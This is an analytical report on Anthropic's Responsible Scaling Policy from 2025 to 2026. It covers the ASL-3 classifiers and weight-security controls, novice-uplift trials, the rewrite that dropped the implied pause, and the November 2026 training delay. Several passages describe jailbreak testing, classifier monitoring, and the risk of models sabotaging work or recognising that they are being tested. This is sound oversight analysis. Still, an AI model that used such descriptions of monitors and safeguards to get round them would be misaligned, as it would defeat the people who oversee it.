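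Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, but could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed the model did not need them. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

A precaution like this is easier to justify when the response costs less. In the worked example, a response that costs 20 and removes 90 percent of the loss is worth using if the chance of danger is above about 22 percent. If it costs 5, that threshold falls to about 6 percent. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost of ASL-3 to its operations as reasonable, so the company could justify the precaution while far from certain that Opus 4 was dangerous.

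### What the safeguards are for

Making a weapon involves many difficult steps, so Anthropic expected that a novice would need a model's help over a long period and many exchanges. It designed the ASL-3 safeguards to interrupt that kind of help rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and block a narrow range of harmful content in real time. Anthropic defined prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed. The company also pays outsiders who report serious jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen the classifiers against new ones within days or weeks.

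When Anthropic repeated the biology questions from one of its routine safety tests with these safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. But those questions were simple, single requests, and outside testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked. Anthropic said it knew how to fix them. The classifiers also block some legitimate questions. At launch, they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

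Access controls reduce the harm from wrongly blocked questions. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need to ask some of the same questions as a person making a weapon. Anthropic can exempt such an organisation from some of the blocking after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage rules. It continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on.

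None of this helps if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, so Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls along with the classifiers. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, this makes a thief more likely to be noticed before finishing the copy. The limits were preliminary in May 2025, and Anthropic expected to tighten them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

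### Whether the plan caused the work

The best evidence that the written response made a difference comes from Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. In February 2026, he wrote that the company had made its models more resistant to jailbreaks for weapons-related uses than it would have without something very much like the RSP. Researchers had prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

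Karnofsky gave even more weight to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked questions, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that outside companies offering Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. He thought that without a public goal and an official responsible for it, only some of them would have worked on the problem, and protection would have been weak.

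Publishing a report on the safeguards had a similar effect. Karnofsky said that when colleagues wanted to loosen something, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

The timing fits his account. METR's commentary on the laboratory trial, written by one of the trial's senior authors, estimates that recent weapons classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A company that waited for the final test results before starting would have had to delay the model or release it without finished classifiers. The commentary advises having tested safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

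Karnofsky is an insider, however, with family and financial ties to Anthropic, and he was defending a rewrite of the RSP that he had led. There is also no comparison group to show what Anthropic would have done without the policy, and it might have built classifiers anyway, out of concern about weapons or to protect its reputation. His account is more credible because it includes unflattering points, such as his doubt about whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received. It is reasonable evidence that the policy sped up and organised the work, but it doesn't show how much risk the work removed.

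He thought the RSP had helped Anthropic build up its security staff and capacity, but had also directed much of their effort toward protecting the weights, especially toward limiting outgoing data. He considered the data limits a fairly good bet, though he worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some believed it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the data limits.

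Anthropic adopted the less demanding reading on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. It amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It is hard to judge how minor it was without knowing how many employees could get that access, but the timing is troubling. A company that writes its own standard can meet a deadline by improving its security or by narrowing the standard, and Anthropic did some of both. The written plan was less binding than it looked, though it still put pressure on the company because the amendment was public and critics noticed it.

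### The grey zone

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone, and Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity". By then its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, but passing those tests is only weak evidence of danger.

Anthropic said it had supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. It did not name the trial, but the published one that best fits is the eight-week study of novices by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic staff helped design and run that study, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers, helped fund it.

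The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know who had used AI. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
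| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5% | 7% |

AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 63 percent of the other group. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

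Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, but anything from 0.7 to 2.4 times was plausible. This surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Some lowered their risk estimates as a result.

They were right to lower them only a little. The trial had about a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, and at least a 95 percent chance of finding no significant benefit if AI made no difference. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the trial found no significant benefit, should therefore go from 50 to about 60 percent confident that AI made no difference. The trial is better evidence against a tripling of the odds, since the same calculation with a tripling in place of a doubling gives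 about 78 percent.

The trial could also have understated or overstated the danger. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined group could practise for longer than eight weeks or use specialised biology tools. But the researchers supplied a complete laboratory, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, whereas someone making a weapon would have to obtain the materials and combine all the steps.

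The result was also out of date by the time it was published. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. According to METR, AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A large AI company could afford that, but a trial this long is far too slow to inform a decision about a particular release.

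In its commentary, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check how well the quick tests predict what novices can do. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the researchers have recruited participants. Companies would still release models between trials, so the proposal works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and they can tighten the safeguards later. A company may be unable to tighten them if it has published the model's weights, because it cannot take the weights back.

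*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which appeared eight days after the laboratory trial, gave a much more worrying result. It reported that on computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons, novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. The two results are compatible, because a model may be very good at explaining biology and designing experiments while giving a beginner less help with the practical work. But a company deciding whether its model significantly helps a novice make a weapon needs to know how much each kind of help matters. Anthropic was already uncertain about the relative importance of knowledge and laboratory skill when it released Opus 4.

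Anthropic could act despite this uncertainty because its rule did not require proof of danger. A rule requiring strong evidence that the model had passed the threshold would probably have left Opus 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic kept the safeguards on and continued to improve them.

### Rivals and governments

Anthropic had hoped that reaching an important threshold would also help it persuade other companies and governments to act. This matters for safety because someone Claude refuses to help can turn to a rival model. In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic said that this part of its plan had mostly failed, although it saw some effect. Because Anthropic was unsure whether its own models had passed the threshold, it had a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth.

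OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within a few months of its publication in 2023. OpenAI activated its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability when it released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, eight weeks after Claude Opus 4, and used them again for GPT-5's reasoning model on August 7. The safeguards included automated monitors that screened conversations about biology. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

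These dates don't show that the rivals were following Anthropic's example. OpenAI had published the current version of its framework in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The companies were building models of similar ability and using some of the same tests, so they would have had reason to worry at about the same time anyway. Anthropic's 2023 policy may have influenced them more than its activation of ASL-3 did, by encouraging them to write their own thresholds and safeguards. They had those safeguards ready to activate when their models approached the thresholds.

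Anthropic had planned its response, but no government had said in advance what it would do if a company reported that it could not rule out this capability, or which official would be responsible. Anthropic expected to show governments its evidence and argue for action. Clearer test results would have strengthened that argument, but officials would still have had to start by working out what to do.

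## Anthropic's higher thresholds, which had no workable safeguards

ASL-3 was the highest level for which Anthropic had worked out safeguards in detail. Its policy also set thresholds for more capable models, which would trigger ASL-4 and then ASL-5, but the company had barely begun to decide what safeguards those levels would include. In February 2026, before its models had reached those thresholds, Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew most of what it had implied about stopping.

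### What ASL-4 and ASL-5 would have required

Anthropic deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined. When it wrote the first RSP in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs, and staff found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away, so they planned to add the details later. They also expected some safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and hoped that by then the dangers would be clear enough for governments to help.

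Anthropic defined the thresholds more clearly than the safeguards. Williams and Freund quote the two thresholds for AI research in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. CBRN-4 was the next weapons threshold above the one that Claude Opus 4 had approached.

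Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said people generally understood that a model at CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would need safeguards to stop state-backed attackers from stealing its weights, and perhaps from jailbreaking it. The old ASL-4 security standard corresponded roughly to Level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale, the level meant to prevent theft by states. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. RAND judged it "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

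The policy also had to address the risk that a very capable model would pursue its own goals. At AI R&D-4, it would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Security engineers could work from RAND's list of measures, but there was no comparable list for showing that a model more capable than its overseers was safe.

In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to be able to withstand state attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be much the same as a pause.

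Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy therefore implied a default response to the higher thresholds, which was to pause, but the company came to think it should not pause alone.

The policy had always included an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader, and applied if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This covered fairly ordinary competition between AI companies.

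### Pressure on the people assessing risk

According to Karnofsky, the urgency of the ASL-3 work had disappeared by the time Anthropic turned to ASL-4, and the new goals seemed daunting and abstract. Staff could try long shots, which might produce very strong safeguards but would probably waste a lot of effort. Or they could improve security in small steps and hope that a law pausing everyone, or slower AI progress, would keep them from having to meet the requirements soon.

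He thought the policy also distorted risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would have to pause or slow down unilaterally, which could badly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. But he did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgements.

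Karnofsky concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Making Claude hard to jailbreak for weapons-related uses had turned out to be achievable, but the higher goals were not close to achievable. He and others had set those goals by working out what would make the risk low, without asking what staff could do in the time available. He had assumed that companies would object to impossible requirements, or that people would eventually find a way to meet them.

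His second condition was that a target has to be clearly worth meeting. A company that publicly commits to the wrong safeguard will take people away from better work.

Karnofsky's testimony about the pressure is fairly credible because it reflects poorly on his employer. But he had been arguing for the rewrite since February 2025, and the pressure was one of his main reasons. He did not identify a decision that would have gone differently without the pressure. If nobody made an unreasonable judgement, the evidence shows only that there was a temptation, and outsiders cannot check whether it affected a close decision.

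It is also hard to tell which feature of the higher levels caused the problems. Vague requirements may explain why engineers lacked urgency, but the prospect of an alarm triggering a pause of unknown length better explains the pressure on evaluators. With a less disruptive first response, evaluators would have had much less reason to avoid an alarm, even if the safeguards were equally vague. Karnofsky's account is therefore stronger evidence against a default response that is too disruptive to carry out than against writing thresholds early.

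The undefined levels also prompted at least one useful exercise. In 2025, Anthropic practised the kind of safety argument its policy would later require, focusing on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. It wanted to find gaps in its plans and try out internal and external review before a release depended on them. It called the result a risk report because it did not claim to have reduced the risk to any set level.

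### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the RSP removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, attributes this change to the risk that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

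The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 covers four capabilities.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
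| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Sabotage by models that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
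| Automating research in AI or other sensitive fields | Research stronger security, keep and analyse records of AI development, test alignment and jailbreak resistance, and get outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for the industry on known weapons and sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. For new weapons and automated research, its own plan is weaker than what it recommends. It also makes promises aimed at following the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

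This is more honest than a threshold with a safeguard level that exists only in name. The table shows legislators that Anthropic's own promises are not enough to keep the risk from automated AI research low. But the policy does not specify what Anthropic will do if a model reaches that threshold before the industry has followed the recommendation. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its own, weaker plan.

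The rewrite replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold based on the higher one. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 sets two conditions, either of which meets the threshold. The first is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

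Because progress compounds, doubling the pace is a larger change than it may sound. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient at using it:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute

year at double the pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times as much

An alarm based on observed progress could therefore come late. At double the usual pace, the ninefold increase of a normal year takes six months. If Anthropic needed six months of results to be confident that the pace had doubled, that increase would already have happened. Anthropic would also have to work out how much of the acceleration came from automation rather than from hiring or buying more chips. The policy reduces the delay by letting Anthropic act on a doubling it expects but has not yet seen, and by requiring only that automation be a plausible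 cause.

AI R&D-4 would probably have given an earlier warning, since a model will likely be able to do an entry-level researcher's job before it can replace the entire research staff. Anthropic gave up that lead time when it merged the thresholds. It acknowledges in version 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds that trigger less demanding measures, and adding them would be a good change.

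The rewrite also added sabotage as a category of risk and removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals. They suggest Anthropic may have come to think these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promises. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on its public models and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. In it, Anthropic judges the danger given the models' capabilities and safeguards, and gives its reasons for continuing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if the decision to proceed relies partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what rivals already create.

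The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades itself on them. They have dates, so work can begin before a model reaches a threshold. This is useful because Anthropic's leaders think the company may reach the higher thresholds within two years.

### How Anthropic has graded its goals

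By October 2026, Anthropic had removed four goals from the Roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the original wording, the changes and the company's verdicts.

| Goal | First target date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Completed on March 29, with no new goal afterwards |
| Ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | "Broadly achieved" on September 30, after changes to the goal |
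| Checking that training follows Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19 |
| Finding jailbreaks better than outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6, 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic had chosen the comparison before it knew the result, and finished almost three months early. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only the biological classifiers.

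One of the security projects bears directly on the safeguards that ASL-4 had lacked. Anthropic wanted to simulate, at a very small scale, how its researchers would work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In May, it postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could improve ordinary security, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and tested how much they slowed people's work, but it had done little on physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

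That is progress toward a safeguard that had seemed out of reach, and Anthropic made it after dropping the implied pause. This fits Karnofsky's view that smaller goals lead to more progress. The project also shows how easily a company can change a non-binding goal. To postpone it by four and a half months, Anthropic only had to write a note explaining that something else was more important. The explanation was reasonable, and Karnofsky had worried that Anthropic was neglecting ordinary security, but a company could write a similar note to justify a delay it wanted for a much worse reason.

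The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It did this, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It also tested its arguments for the models' safety less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment.

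To its credit, Anthropic was candid about this shortfall. But alignment is the area where the old ASL-4 offered the least, and eight months of more achievable goals did not change that. The company could set a good target for jailbreaks because it could count them, but a target for trustworthy behaviour is much harder to write when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Anthropic met the wording of its data retention goal by writing an internal report and deciding what to do next. It decided against setting a new goal with a target date, because it had started a larger project and thought other internal processes would keep that project moving. Outsiders learned little from this about whether the risk had fallen.

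### The argument over the dropped pause

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would have broken a well-known promise and attracted public scrutiny, perhaps even regulation. Now Anthropic can publish a Risk Report admitting that the risk is too high and explain why it is proceeding anyway, which would probably attract much less attention.

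They also thought a pause could have shown others that Anthropic took the danger seriously. But Karnofsky thought that in the political conditions of early 2026, pausing while the evidence was still ambiguous would make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for rivals to raise money and recruit. He did not rule out a future pause, but he doubted that anyone could specify the right circumstances in advance.

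The value of Anthropic's promise to pause depends on whether the company would have kept it. In the worked example, a threshold that reliably leads to stopping is worth 3.8. If pressure leads evaluators to explain away half the alarms, that falls to 1.9. A threshold with no default response, where the company has an even chance of building a safeguard after the alarm, is worth 1.05. Even if dropping the pause removed the pressure completely, the change would be an improvement only if the company would have kept its promise less than about 55 percent of the time.

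Karnofsky thought no frontier company would pause or slow down much on its own because of such a policy, and Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would. If they were right, Anthropic gave up little protection by dropping its commitment to pause. The calculation leaves out the commercial reasons a company can still have to understate danger after dropping that commitment, which favors the new policy. It also assumes that stopping removes 90 percent of the loss even if rivals continue, which favors the old one.

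Critics also complained about trust. Many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise to stop, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for that impression, but argued that people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy. That standard is fair for an internal plan but less satisfactory for a public promise, because employees, customers and legislators may have relied on the promise when deciding how much to worry.

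The change could also weaken other companies' policies. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund feared that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to drop their own pause commitments without adopting Risk Reports or Roadmaps. Karnofsky thought little would be lost, since he did not expect those companies to pause either. He preferred an open revision to a last-minute one, which would have shown rivals that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

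The best-supported objection is that Anthropic grades itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He pointed out that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides whether the argument is good. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required independent review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and the report was also significantly redacted.

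Karnofsky replied that outsiders can compare companies' actual reports, and that Anthropic wanted regular external review as soon as possible. It was already running pilots, but had trouble finding reviewers without conflicts of interest. Many potential reviewers work at nonprofits that could receive donations from Anthropic's employees, and some know those employees socially. The difficulty is real, but these ties also increase the need for review, because they could make outside criticism too gentle.

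Williams and Freund suggested less demanding improvements. Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither would commit the company to stopping. The staffing promise would ensure that somebody was looking for the missing safeguards.

Williams and Freund eventually became more positive about the rewrite. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards and had promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective ones at comparable cost. They said that whether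 the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for a collective solution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did push harder later in the year. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the rule that Anthropic had stopped applying to itself, but it would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

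### The training delay of November 2026

Amodei made that proposal in an essay on November 30. He also announced in it that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of the model's weights.

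Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. OpenAI had paused training earlier in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Despite Anthropic's delay, Amodei did not favour an open-ended pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei wanted companies to slow down enough to manage the risks, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is an if-then commitment without a threshold, since nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would change its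 mind.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, jumped on the news. A short delay may therefore cost a developer less than its staff fear. But shareholders expected this one to end within weeks or months, so their reaction is a poor guide to how they would treat a pause that might last for years.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model put the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though the group thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued while pretraining was on hold, so most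 of the work toward more capable models went on.

Anthropic also announced an experiment that could have a larger effect. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic continued the experiment throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

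*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but in all of them Anthropic's measures would delay superintelligence by days or weeks.

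Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this close to absurd. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. After seeing the details, he revised that figure to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was more measured but also doubted that careful work and moderate caution would be enough.

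Anthropic wanted more than a delay in capabilities. If its engineers use the six weeks to make the next model's weights much harder to steal, they will reduce a risk that the two-to-three-day estimate does not measure. The delay was well timed for this because those weights do not exist yet and so cannot be stolen. It is harder to say whether six weeks is enough for a meaningful improvement. Amodei's announcement gave a purpose and a minimum length for the delay, but no measure of success.

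Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing, either. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September, when asked about earlier temporary slowdowns, that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

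The delay is good evidence that a company can act without an alarm or a binding promise, which supports Karnofsky's hope that a more flexible policy would not simply mean doing nothing. It is weak evidence that companies can do without thresholds, because Anthropic chose a time and length it could manage. The higher thresholds were for cases in which stopping would be expensive and the company would be looking for reasons to continue.

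Lifland also doubts that thresholds are the best way to slow the industry down, though he wants a much longer slowdown. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at certain capability levels unless safety has kept up. One advantage of a computing limit is that it can apply before anyone has proved what a model can do. But it would restrict harmless research along with dangerous research, and it would not create the missing safeguards. Lifland still thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, even though the science of risk assessment is so poor that officials' decisions will be disputed.

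In November, Anthropic applied something like a threshold. It decided that a new generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had, and waited. It made that decision only recently, by Amodei's account, and did not publish the standard in advance. If it had set and published the standard a year earlier, its engineers might have started sooner and needed a shorter delay, and outsiders could have checked Anthropic against it in January, before the training began.

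## Software and cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI models found mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and many ordinary software flaws. Anthropic had no workable safeguards for its higher thresholds, but in these two cases defenders knew what would help. They already had replacement cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. They could still patch software, although patches now arrived faster than many organisations could safely test them.

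### Who learned of the cryptographic weaknesses first

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms, published their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

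The public first heard from the government on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects America's secret systems, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces this advice. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move the same day.

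Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and valid, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

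This warning was much less ambiguous than the weapons tests on Claude Opus 4. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that if a model finds a complete attack on a cryptographic scheme, experts can run it to see whether it works. Subtler improvements are harder to check and still need expert attention. A confirmed weakness is unlikely to be a false positive, so officials have less to argue about before they act. A failure to find a weakness is less conclusive, because the next model may succeed.

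Green was writing about results that Anthropic had published in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to attack a proposed signature scheme and a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, but anyone following the field had about four months' public warning that AI was becoming good at this work.

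### A replacement designed for quantum computers

Much of today's cryptography depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody had built one, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for replacements in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new weaknesses did not affect these methods.

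Governments had also started the slow move to quantum-proof encryption. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the transition. *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the White House budget office then told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans. In October, NIST issued a roadmap for adopting the post-quantum standards, according to *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026).

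*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the main American deadlines, including the one that the June order brought forward by five years.

| Who has to move | Date before the December warning | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 2030, moved from 2035 in June 2026 | NIST plans a faster schedule for retiring older methods |
| Buyers of new US national security systems | January 1, 2027 | Same date, with advice to speed up the wider transition |
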